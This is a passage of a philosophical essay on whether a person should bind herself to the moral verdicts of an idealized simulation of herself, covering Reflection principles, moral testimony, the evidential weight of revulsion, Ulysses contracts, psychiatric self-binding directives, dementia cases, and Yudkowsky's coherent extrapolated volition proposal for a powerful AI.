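One reason to give the verdict weight comes from a principle about belief that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and called Reflection. A person who obeys it treats her future self as an expert. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it like this:

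Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here A is any claim, Cr₀ is the person's confidence now, and Cr₁ is her confidence at some later time. Supposing that next week she will be 90 percent confident that her roof was leaking today, she should be 90 percent confident of it now. If she doesn't know how confident she will be, she should average the possible levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if she has a 60 percent chance of ending up 90 percent confident and a 40 percent chance of ending up 20 percent confident, she should be 62 percent confident today.

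Van Fraassen first argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that each seem fair to her when she makes them but together guarantee a loss. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) replaces the bets with the example of a weather forecaster. He announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news, but his own methods guarantee that his morning forecast will be below 20 percent, whatever data arrive overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, even if nobody bets against him.

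The woman may seem to be in the same position. If she is sure that three years of honest study would convince her to move her brother, she has no obvious reason to wait three years to agree.

Things other than honest study also change people's minds. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find unrestricted Reflection implausible, and Spohn (2023) calls it well known that the principle holds only under restrictions. Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six kinds. In David Christensen's counterexample, someone is about to take a drug that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that she will believe this gives her no reason to believe it now. In William Talbott's, someone eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this dinner. She will then give it a 10 percent chance of having been spaghetti, because that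 is how often she eats it, but she shouldn't doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. In a more ordinary case from Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that you would think you could after drinking them.

Van Fraassen denies that cases like these refute Reflection. He doesn't count words dictated by a torturer or a hypnotist as expressing the speaker's opinions, so the principle doesn't apply to them. In milder cases, he thinks people should take responsibility for their future beliefs. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet is about to become deficient. The scientist should say that, now that he has been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. This is a sensible reply because the scientist will be there to monitor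 his own reasoning. But the woman who signs the contract won't be in the simulation to do the same, since the only version of her there will be the one whose judgment is in question.

Briggs accepts the exceptions and repairs the principle. A person should obey Reflection if she is certain that her later self will have only true evidence and will respond to it in the way she now considers right. Since hardly anyone can be certain of that, Briggs adds a correction:

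Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her later evidence supports. For example, suppose a magician named Persi will tell you how a coin landed and leave you completely certain that he's right. You think there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, and if he doesn't, he has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly. So if you suppose that he will convince you the coin landed heads, you should now be 95 percent confident that it did. You will be 100 percent confident once he tells you, so D is 5 points.

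If the woman expects to come out of the simulation 95 percent confident that she should move her brother, and thinks simulations that end there overshoot by 35 points on average, she should be 60 percent confident now. But it is unclear how she would estimate the 35 points. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where the professors all believe that faith is a matter of choice, and who expects to leave as a theist. She could see the university as a trap, as an education that would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, or as a bit of both. Her future belief may be a reason to believe in God now if the university is purely an education, but not if it is a trap. The woman can describe her simulation in each of these ways. If her horror at the verdict is evidence of anything, it might help her choose among them.

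### What a principle for values would need

The simulated woman may also want different things, and it is less clear that people should adopt their future desires early. If Harman's fourteen-year-old had a baby now, she would reasonably be glad of it later, but she still has good reason to wait.

Van Fraassen extends his principle to values. He describes a boy, Pierino, who would give three marbles for one block today and knows that in a year he would give three blocks for one marble. A dealer can buy three marbles from him now for one block and sell them back next year for nine, leaving Pierino with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen argues that Pierino can avoid this only if his present valuation lies within the range of those he thinks he may come to have. But a boy who knows that marbles will bore him at sixteen has no reason to be bored with them at six, though he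 does have a reason to be careful about whom he trades with.

In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz states a numerical principle much like Harman's Reflection for Desires: supposing you will later want something to a certain degree, you should want it to that degree now. He finds this plausible only if the change comes from evidence rather than a knock on the head. For example, if you know that tomorrow you will learn something that makes you desperate to spend the weekend in Hamilton, you should already want to go, even though you don't yet know what you will learn.

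A looser version, on which your desires should match the average of what you expect to want, fails even then. In Schwarz's counterexample, Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning if she doesn't buy a ticket. She buys one. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought it, she learns whether she won. If she won, she will hope she did so without spending the dollar, and if she lost, that she didn't waste it. So she was right to buy the ticket even though she was certain she would later hope she hadn't.

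Schwarz argues for the stricter principle by asking how much a person, judging as she does now, would want something given each piece of news she might receive. Her information changes but her basic values don't. The argument therefore applies to the woman if she would learn from the simulation that the ward has excellent nurses, but not if the simulation would leave her thinking that a brother has no special claim on her.

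On the evidential reading, she can avoid this problem by treating "I ought to move him" as a claim that is true or false and asking how confident she would be in it after reflection. The Reflection principle for beliefs then applies, along with its exceptions. Her later certainty would justify deferring only if the simulation produced it by giving her evidence about what she owes him, without damaging her sense of what counts as evidence.

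### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Even if the simulated woman is reliable, many philosophers find it odd to act on her word. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but has realized that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Most people wouldn't mind if Eleanor asked the same friend whether fish feel pain. Sarah McGrath thinks this contrast is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If there are deep facts about right and wrong that aren't obvious, some people should be better at finding them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer.

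People may be reluctant to defer to moral experts because such experts are hard to identify. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks this is part of the explanation, but that people also feel they ought to think about moral questions for themselves, however good the expert is. On her account, they would otherwise miss out on moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and judge similar cases. She usually can't get these abilities by hearing the answer, just as she can't learn to swim by hearing swimming described. Hills also thinks that if someone does the right thing only because a friend told her to, her action lacks moral worth because she isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

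Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people often take moral advice and are right to. For example, an engaged couple wonders whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They ask a friend, partly because their own interest in the answer could bias them. Some people are also better at recognizing unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples are disturbing for other reasons. If a man at the edge of a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, we are disturbed because he needed to ask.

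David Enoch, whose objection to idealization came up earlier, goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, so they may be obliged to defer to an expert who is less likely than they are to be wrong.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment are sometimes better off finding someone who can tell them what to do. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) suggests that deferring might almost always be right for someone who can't easily find the answer herself, yet still be worse than finding it herself. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that relying on testimony is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad.

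When other people's lives are at stake, not understanding the verdict seems like a minor drawback. If the verdict about the money is right, it would be self-absorbed of the woman to let strangers die because she hadn't worked out the reasons for herself. But understanding the reasons does have practical uses. If she knows only the verdict and her brother catches pneumonia in his second week on the ward, she can't tell whether the verdict still applies.

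Reliability matters much more. Sliwa's couple were undecided, so a sensible friend's opinion could settle the question for them, but the woman already has a strong conviction that the advice has to outweigh. She and her simulated self disagree about whether caring more about a brother than about strangers is a bias. The company would be assuming an answer to that question if it said she was biased in her brother's favor, just as the couple were biased in favor of a cheaper wedding. She needs some other way to tell how far to trust her conviction.

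### When revulsion was right and when it was wrong

In 1997, the bioethicist Leon Kass defended revulsion in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a well-known essay against human cloning. He conceded that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could fully justify the horror people feel at father-daughter incest, even with consent, or at eating human flesh. Most people are much surer that these things are wrong than of any explanation for why.

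Kass doesn't show that revulsion is reliable, but we can see how it could be. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. Someone who has spent years looking after a disabled brother might similarly sense that a plan is bad for him.

People can also reject an argument because they find its conclusion incredible, even if they can't find the faulty premise. Suppose the simulated woman has a valid argument for moving the brother, with four premises, and the real woman thinks each is 90 percent likely. If the premises are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that all four are true, and the conclusion must be at least that likely. But she was 95 percent sure that the conclusion was false, which would leave at most a 5 percent chance that all four premises are true. She can't keep all of these beliefs, and logic doesn't determine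 which to give up. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered a skeptical argument of Bertrand Russell's, which rested on four assumptions, by saying he was surer that he knew he was holding a pencil than that all four were true. His reply is a good one because people are rarely wrong about whether they are holding a pencil.

People have often been wrong about what is repugnant. Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), argues that disgust is a poor guide to law and morality. She sees it as a fear of contamination, closely tied to our reluctance to think of ourselves as animals that decay. People have directed it at Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes, and used it to justify oppressing them. She has more respect for indignation, which responds to harm or injustice and which people can explain to others.

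Gallup's polls on interracial marriage show how widespread a mistake of this kind can be. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans, 20 percent did, and by 2021 the figure was 94 percent. Gallup asked about approval, not disgust, but much of the opposition was visceral. The stronger evidence that the majority in 1958 was wrong is that these marriages wronged nobody and that common claims about them, such as that the children would be inferior, were false. The change in opinion doesn't prove this by itself, since a society can also come to approve of something bad, and the people who approve today were shaped by that change.

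In other cases, the people who recoiled were right. In 1920, the German jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a scholarly argument for allowing doctors to kill incurably disabled patients whose lives they considered worthless. Hoche calculated the yearly cost of each patient's care and complained that the money and labor could do more good elsewhere. Under the Nazis, doctors gassed about 70,000 patients. Clemens von Galen, the Bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from his pulpit in August 1941. Hitler halted the gassings that month, though doctors went on killing patients in other ways. Galen argued that the same reasoning would allow the killing of badly wounded soldiers, but a parishioner who was merely horrified, and couldn't have answered Hoche's figures, was right too.

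We might be able to distinguish these cases by what people are responding to, but not by how strongly they feel. The woman imagines her brother lying in a wet bed because only one nurse is on duty at night. She is responding to a harm she can explain to anyone, so her horror is closer to what Nussbaum calls indignation than to disgust at a neighbor's marriage.

Her horror is also one-sided, because she has washed her brother's face every Sunday for years and has never met the strangers. If she had, she might be equally horrified at letting them die. Her horror is good evidence that the ward would be bad for him, which her simulated self presumably knew, but it is weaker evidence that moving him would be wrong once she counts everyone.

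### Working out the odds

The woman can estimate how far her revulsion should lower her confidence in the verdict. Call an outcome acceptable if it would be morally all right to bring it about. She needs four probabilities:

| | If the outcome is acceptable | If it is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the procedure endorses it | *a* = 0.9 | *b* = 0.05 |
| Chance that she abhors it | *f* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.9 |

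If the procedure endorses an outcome and she abhors it, the odds that it is acceptable are

posterior odds = prior odds × *a*/*b* × *f*/*h*

The prior odds are the odds that an outcome is acceptable before she considers the verdict or her reaction. Suppose they are even, so that 1,000 of 2,000 possible outcomes are acceptable. The procedure endorses 900 of the acceptable outcomes and 50 of the unacceptable ones, so its endorsement raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. She abhors 90 of the 900 and 45 of the 50, so if she abhors an endorsed outcome, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

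Now suppose she abhors only 1 percent of acceptable outcomes, so that *f* is 0.01. She then abhors 9 of the 900 acceptable outcomes and still abhors 45 of the 50 unacceptable ones, so the odds are 1 to 5 that an outcome she abhors is acceptable. The procedure is as good as before, but a verdict she abhors is now probably wrong.

Revulsion therefore counts against a verdict whenever *f* is smaller than *h*, however reliable the procedure is. How much it counts depends on the ratio between them, which varies by topic. Many Americans in 1958 would have recoiled from any interracial marriage, good or bad, so for them *f* was about as high as *h* and their revulsion wasn't useful evidence. People probably recoil less often from acceptable ways of treating a dependent relative. But the woman will find it hard to know her own *f*. If she avoids whatever repels her, she will rarely discover that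 some of it was fine, so she may underestimate *f*.

She could also count her horror twice, by setting the prior odds low because moving her brother seems dreadful and then multiplying by *f*/*h*. What she should do depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the final odds.

The formula assumes that the procedure's mistakes are independent of hers. Among acceptable outcomes, and likewise among unacceptable ones, she must be as likely to abhor those the procedure endorses as those it rejects. That is unlikely here, because the simulation starts from her. Suppose that she and her simulated self both give too little attention to people who can't speak for themselves. The bad outcomes that the procedure endorses will then tend to be ones she doesn't abhor. Perhaps she abhors only 25 of those 50 outcomes, instead of 45. With *f* back at 0.1, the odds that an endorsed outcome she abhors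 is acceptable are then 90 to 25, or 3.6 to 1, so her horror is weaker evidence than she thought.

Her lack of revulsion is also much weaker evidence that an outcome is acceptable. Under independence, if the procedure endorsed an outcome and she didn't abhor it, the odds that it was acceptable would be 810 to 5, or 162 to 1. With the shared blind spot, they are 810 to 25, or about 32 to 1.

Shared biases can also make her horror stronger evidence. If her simulated self is squeamish about the same harmless things, the procedure will already have rejected many of them, so she will abhor fewer of the acceptable outcomes it endorses. If she abhors only 30 of the 900 acceptable outcomes it endorses, and still 45 of the 50 unacceptable ones, the odds that an outcome she abhors is acceptable are 2 to 3. She probably shares both kinds of bias with her simulated self, and she can't easily tell which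 matters more.

The company can also change these numbers. If it learns to word its verdicts so gently that customers hardly ever recoil, both *h* and *f* will fall. The woman might then read that her brother is going to "a more social setting" and feel nothing.

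## When is it rational to give up one's veto?

Even if a verdict that horrifies the woman has a two in three chance of being acceptable, she may be unwise to bind herself to it. That depends on what she would gain or lose if the verdict is acceptable and if it isn't, and on whether her refusal is the kind that people have good reason to prevent.

### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

Ulysses had good reason to have his crew tie him to the mast. In Pelc's retelling, the goddess Circe warns him about the Sirens before he sails, so he knows what will tempt him and that his judgment will fail. He wants to get home, and he expects to want that again once the ship is out of earshot. He begs for release only while he can hear the Sirens. Pelc asks which Ulysses the crew should trust, and the agreement between his earlier and later wishes seems a good reason to trust the one who gave the order.

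In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a harder case. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he changes his mind and asks her to consent.

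According to Parfit, most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him, whatever its terms. A general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary can still call off the attack. So the wife needs a reason to think that her husband can't release her. She might decide that something has clouded his judgment, as addiction clouds the judgment of a smoker begging for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. Or she might feel that the young man she married is gone, and that the cynical landowner who replaced him can't release her from a promise she made to someone else. Parfit thinks she could sincerely believe this, because it was the young man she loved.

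Neither reason applies to the woman with the simulation. Suppose she signs on a Monday, receives the verdict about her brother on Friday, and refuses it after a week's thought. Nothing has clouded her judgment, and she has had little time to become a different person. Her view of the public ward hasn't changed either, and she would have called the plan monstrous if anyone had suggested it that Monday. The nobleman's wife is protecting ideals that the young man held and could describe to her, whereas the company would be overruling the woman on behalf of an earlier self who disagreed with her only about whether to trust the procedure.

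The company might reply that the simulated woman is a better judge than the woman who refuses, just as the calm Ulysses was a better judge than Ulysses straining at the ropes. But the calm Ulysses gave the order himself, whereas the simulated woman wasn't the one who signed. The woman who signed was no better a judge of what to do about her brother than the woman who refuses, and in one respect she was worse, because she hadn't heard the verdict or the reasons for it.

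### Keeping a commitment after hearing the verdict

The woman might simply resolve to follow the verdict, without a contract. Some philosophers think a rational person sometimes sticks to a resolution even when she would now prefer to drop it.

The most extreme example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. You know you will have no reason to drink it once you have been paid, so you will find it hard to intend to. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think it is rational to drink it. They argue that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves your concerns, and people who stick to such plans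 get the million. Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible.

The woman would face a similar puzzle if the company accepted only clients who sincerely intended to obey every verdict. Suppose that obeying its earlier verdicts has doubled her savings and caught a tumor early, and the company then issues the verdict about her brother. A resolute client would comply. But according to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan that people can defend both when they make it and when they act on it. If the woman thinks that wrecking her brother's life outweighs everything the company has done for her, she can't defend the plan now. She also received the benefits, while her brother would bear much of the harm.

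Michael Bratman's statement of the resolute view, quoted in Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, applies only to someone who has received no unanticipated information and whose basic values haven't changed. The woman could be said to have anticipated the verdict, because she knew that a few verdicts in a hundred would be abhorrent. Someone who bets on a horse can't call off the bet because the horse lost, but the bettor has learned only that he was unlucky. The woman has also learned what she would have to do, and to whom, and she has read the explanation without finding it convincing.

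Bratman's own account is more moderate. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005), he considers a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine, because a second would ruin her evening's work. When someone offers her a second glass, she briefly prefers to drink it, just this once. Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favor of her policy, unless she distrusts how she formed it. Normally a clear present preference would override this presumption, and ignoring the preference would be "policy worship". But the diner knows that she would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have turned it down, which can make it rational to stick to her policy.

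This *no-regret condition* doesn't support obeying the verdict about the ward. If the woman moves her brother and keeps her present values, she will regret it, and if she refuses, she will probably be glad. With the drug that would end her grief, she would probably be glad of either choice, unlike the diner, who would regret giving in. Bratman also allows that some regret is misguided, and Harman's doubts about gladness apply to regret too.

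Bratman's other argument for the diner also counts against the woman's resolution. He thinks an attitude has a better claim to represent where a person stands if it organizes her thought and action over time. The diner's policy does this, while her desire for a second glass concerns only the present moment. The woman's devotion to her brother has organized her thought and action for the last six years, and her resolution is recent.

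Someone can also regret having trusted her earlier intention, which is different from regretting how things turned out. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that intentions are stable because people aim to avoid this kind of regret. On this account, someone who forms an intention expects to keep seeing it as representing her until she has carried it out. The woman can't expect this of a resolution to do whatever the simulation recommends, but she could reasonably expect it of a resolution to take the verdict seriously, read the whole explanation, and not decide on the first night.

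### What binding is worth

The woman may still be right to sign a contract that the company will enforce. Enforcement would bind her even if she later had no reason to comply, just as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast. Whether she should sign depends on whether she would do better, on average, without the power to refuse.

Suppose that carrying out a verdict gains 1 if the outcome is acceptable and loses 5 if it isn't, and that refusing gains 0. On the earlier figures, the odds that an endorsed outcome is acceptable are 18 to 1, so following the procedure is worth

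18/19 × 1 − 1/19 × 5 ≈ +0.68

per verdict. That looks like a good reason to sign. But signing makes a difference only to the verdicts she would otherwise refuse. If those are exactly the ones she abhors, the odds are 2 to 1:

2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 5 = −1

So she should keep her veto, even though the procedure is very reliable and her horror is misplaced two times in three, because an unacceptable verdict does five times as much harm as an acceptable one does good.

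The answer changes if her revulsion is nearly uninformative. Suppose she would abhor half of the acceptable outcomes (*f* = 0.5) and only slightly more of the unacceptable ones (*h* = 0.6). The odds that an abhorred verdict is acceptable are then 15 to 1, and carrying it out is worth about +0.63.

| | Informative revulsion (*f* = 0.1, *h* = 0.9) | Nearly uninformative revulsion (*f* = 0.5, *h* = 0.6) |
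|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts she abhors | 14% | 51% |
| Odds that an abhorred verdict is acceptable | 2 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Value of carrying out an abhorred verdict | −1 | +0.63 |
| Average value per verdict with a veto | +0.83 | +0.37 |
| Average value per verdict without a veto | +0.68 | +0.68 |

In general, binding oneself is worthwhile only if the odds that an abhorred verdict is acceptable exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, which here is 5 to 1. Even at odds of 3.6 to 1, as in the case where she and her simulated self shared a blind spot, carrying out an abhorred verdict would have an expected value of about −0.30.

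The sizes of the gain and the loss matter just as much. If the money would save several lives, the gain from an acceptable verdict might be 5 instead of 1. Carrying out an abhorred verdict would then be worth about +1.67, even at odds of 2 to 1. She would be wrong to refuse it, but she might not need a contract to stop her, because she could do the same calculation after hearing the verdict and decide that she should probably go along with it.

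The same is true when revulsion is uninformative. A man who is terrified of needles recoils from injections he needs about as often as from injections that would harm him, so his revulsion is hardly evidence against an injection. If he could remember this calmly in the clinic, he could keep his veto. He has reason to give it up only if he expects to panic and refuse. He is then like Ulysses, because he knows in advance how his judgment will fail, probably from having walked out of clinics before and regretted it. The woman, by contrast, has never refused a verdict like this one and then regretted it.

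The overall figure of +0.68 matters if the company won't run the simulation for anyone who keeps a veto. She must then choose between accepting every verdict and getting none, and the first is better on average. A veto can also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Considering each verdict takes time, and relatives who dislike one could bully her into refusing it. These are reasons to give up the veto, but on the first set of figures she loses about 0.14 per verdict by doing so, so avoiding the drawbacks would have to be worth more than that.

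### Waiting and trying it out

The woman could take a month to have her sister and an independent nurse investigate the plan, instead of obeying the verdict at once or refusing it forever. Suppose that, among the verdicts she abhors, they would approve 90 percent of the acceptable ones and 10 percent of the unacceptable ones. Of 300 abhorred verdicts, 200 are acceptable, so they would approve 180 of those and 10 of the other 100. Carrying out only the approved verdicts would gain 180 and lose 50, an average of about +0.43 across all 300. Refusing them all would average 0, and binding herself to carry them all out would average −1.

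A month's delay is therefore worthwhile if the loss from waiting is less than 0.43. The loss may be greater than that if strangers will die while she waits. But urgency alone doesn't favor giving up the veto, since she could keep the veto and agree to decide within a day.

It could be better still for her brother to spend a trial month on the ward while his current nursing home keeps his room. If a bad month meant a loss of 0.5 instead of 5, and the month revealed whether the move was acceptable, trying all 300 plans would gain 200 and lose 50, an average of +0.5 per plan. However, a month could reveal only some of what she needs to know, such as whether he gets bedsores and whether anyone talks to him. It could not show whether the strangers' claim on her money is stronger than his. She also could not undo the month if it frightened him so badly that he stopped trusting her.

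A month's trial of the drug is harder to reverse than it looks, because by the end the drug would already have changed the woman who has to decide whether to continue, and she might see no reason to stop. She would do better to arrange in advance to stop after a month, wait for the effects to wear off, and then decide. She might well need a binding agreement for this, known as a Ulysses contract. Signing it would be sensible, because she would want to stop the drug when she signed and would understand why she might later ask to stay on it.

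### How people bind themselves in practice

Some people with severe mental illness make similar arrangements. In a *self-binding directive*, a person consents, while well, to hospital admission and treatment that she expects to refuse when ill.

In late 2017, 932 people with bipolar disorder completed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. One question asked whether it was a good idea for people to state in advance that they want their care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 77 percent said yes, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent said no. They also analyzed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave. Of the 463 who supported the idea, 89 percent said that illness distorts their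 thinking. One wrote that she wants to die only when she is in a depressive state.

Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half raised practical worries, such as plans going out of date. Forty percent said their thinking when unwell can still be valid. One described being happy and productive when manic, and expected psychiatrists to insist on treating the mania anyway. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". These opponents' objection resembles the woman's because they deny that the later person is a worse judge.

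The survey can't show how common these opinions are among people with bipolar disorder. The response rate was under 6 percent, counting carers who filled in a parallel questionnaire, and most respondents were white, female and well educated. The question also began by saying that some people think the idea is good. But the reasons respondents gave are informative whatever the exact percentages. Of those who gave reasons, 62 percent had been hospitalized for their mental health at least once, so many were describing a change they had been through and recovered from. Most also seemed to assume that a directive should apply only when a person has lost the capacity to make decisions about treatment.

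The law generally makes the same assumption. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares three European jurisdictions and treats it as impermissible to override a refusal by someone with the capacity to make it. The Netherlands has had specific rules for self-binding directives since 2008. An independent physician must confirm that the person has capacity when she writes the directive. The directive must specify when treatment should begin, what it may involve, how long it may last, and when it must stop. The woman's contract, by contrast, specifies only that the company will do whatever the simulation concludes.

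Few people in the Netherlands have used these rules, partly because getting legal authorization for treatment can take more than four weeks, which is too long in a crisis. For an interview study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) spoke to seven people with directives, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. Most of those with directives thought they had gained control over their lives, though the people who volunteered for the interviews may have been unusually satisfied with their directives. Some participants also said that a directive can make force unnecessary, because reminding a patient of what she wrote may persuade her to accept treatment. Such a reminder could help the woman too, without requiring her to give up her veto.

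Germany doesn't let people set conditions under which professionals must treat them by force. In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for "advance choice documents", where people record their decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric care. These apply only when the person has lost capacity, and the relevant section was not in force when the Act received royal assent in December 2025. Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025* tells practitioners not to expect substantial changes before 2027.

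A randomized trial also provides good evidence, but about ordinary psychiatric directives, which state a person's preferences without binding her to treatment she later refuses. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. The researchers offered half of them a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness, to help write a directive. Over the next year, 27.0 percent of this group were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 39.9 percent of the others. But only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from the conversations and support. The trial shows that planning ahead with help can reduce coercion, but it didn't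 test whether giving up the power to refuse makes people better off.

### Margo

Dementia is a harder case than bipolar disorder because the person who objects may never recover and agree that the directive was right, and because she may be happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around at random, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. A medical student who got to know her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo had signed a document, while she was well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

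Dworkin thinks that Margo's earlier decision still has authority. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall 2024) explains that he distinguishes between two kinds of interest. Margo has *experiential* interests in pleasant experiences, such as eating her sandwiches, and *critical* interests in whatever makes her life as a whole a good one. People form convictions about their critical interests, for example that they should be independent or shouldn't end their lives in confusion. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin looks to the view she used to hold.

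Rebecca Dresser replies that a patient's interests depend on her current physical and mental capacities. She thinks it is nonsense to claim that dignity or privacy still affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. On this view, Margo's doctors should consider whether treatment would be good for Margo as she is now, and since she enjoys her life, they should give her the antibiotics.

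Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that past values can matter, but thinks Dworkin is too quick to discount the present person's values. She argues that someone can value things without having a view of her life as a whole, as long as she can say what is good about them and recognize that she could be wrong. She thinks many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still do this, and that others should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. In later work, she argues that the ability to care about something is enough. Margo's enjoyment of sandwiches doesn't show whether she meets either standard. Pride in a painting she had made, or worry about a friend, would be better evidence.

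Franklin-Hall thinks all three are too quick to give exclusive authority to either the past or the present. He describes Mr. Amato, who is reasonably content in a care home but walks around half undressed, although privacy and propriety used to matter a lot to him. Franklin-Hall asks whether Mr. Amato can still understand what he valued and why. If he can, he has changed his mind, and the old value no longer counts. If he can't, he has lost the value without revising it, and it remains his last considered judgment. His children could then reasonably want the staff to keep him dressed, while still respecting the friendships he has made there. This seems right for Mr. Amato, who would lose little by being kept dressed, but it is harder to accept if honoring the old value means letting a happy woman die.

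Dutch courts faced a case of this kind after a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in 2016, relying on a directive the woman had written earlier. The directive also said that she wanted to choose the moment herself, and in the nursing home she had sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. The criminal courts acquitted the doctor. Even someone who agrees with Dworkin could be uneasy about the case, because it was unclear what the woman's earlier self had decided.

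These philosophers disagree about Margo, but all their views support the woman with the simulation when she refuses the drug. She still has a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin would not let her past decisions overrule her present ones. He also holds that nothing can improve someone's life in the critical sense unless she endorses it at some level. The woman easily passes Jaworska's tests. She also remembers signing the contract and understands why she did it, so if she now rejects it, she has changed her mind by Franklin-Hall's standard.

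Franklin-Hall deliberately leaves out the interests of other people, so none of this settles what she owes her brother or the strangers.

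## How do proposals for a powerful AI treat outcomes that people would recoil from?

If the woman signs her contract, a bad verdict will mostly hurt her and her brother. CEV would apply the same idea to everyone alive, few of whom would have agreed to it. Yudkowsky proposed it for people who might build an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future. He feared they would give the AI a few moral principles, get some of them wrong, and leave no way to correct the mistake. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want after more thought, though he expected some of the results to horrify people.

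### What CEV would do

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's *decision* from their *volition*, which is what an idealized version of them would want. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. An idealized Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

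Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer, became more like the people they wish they were, and went through these changes together. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so CEV isn't a majority vote.

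Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a first step. It would work out what program humanity would want to run and then replace itself with the result, which might be a different AI, a constitution, or nothing. The programmers wouldn't have to get everything right at the start, because the process could correct their errors. But the choice of a replacement might also be the most important decision anyone ever carried out.

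Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far the AI should trust its predictions. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

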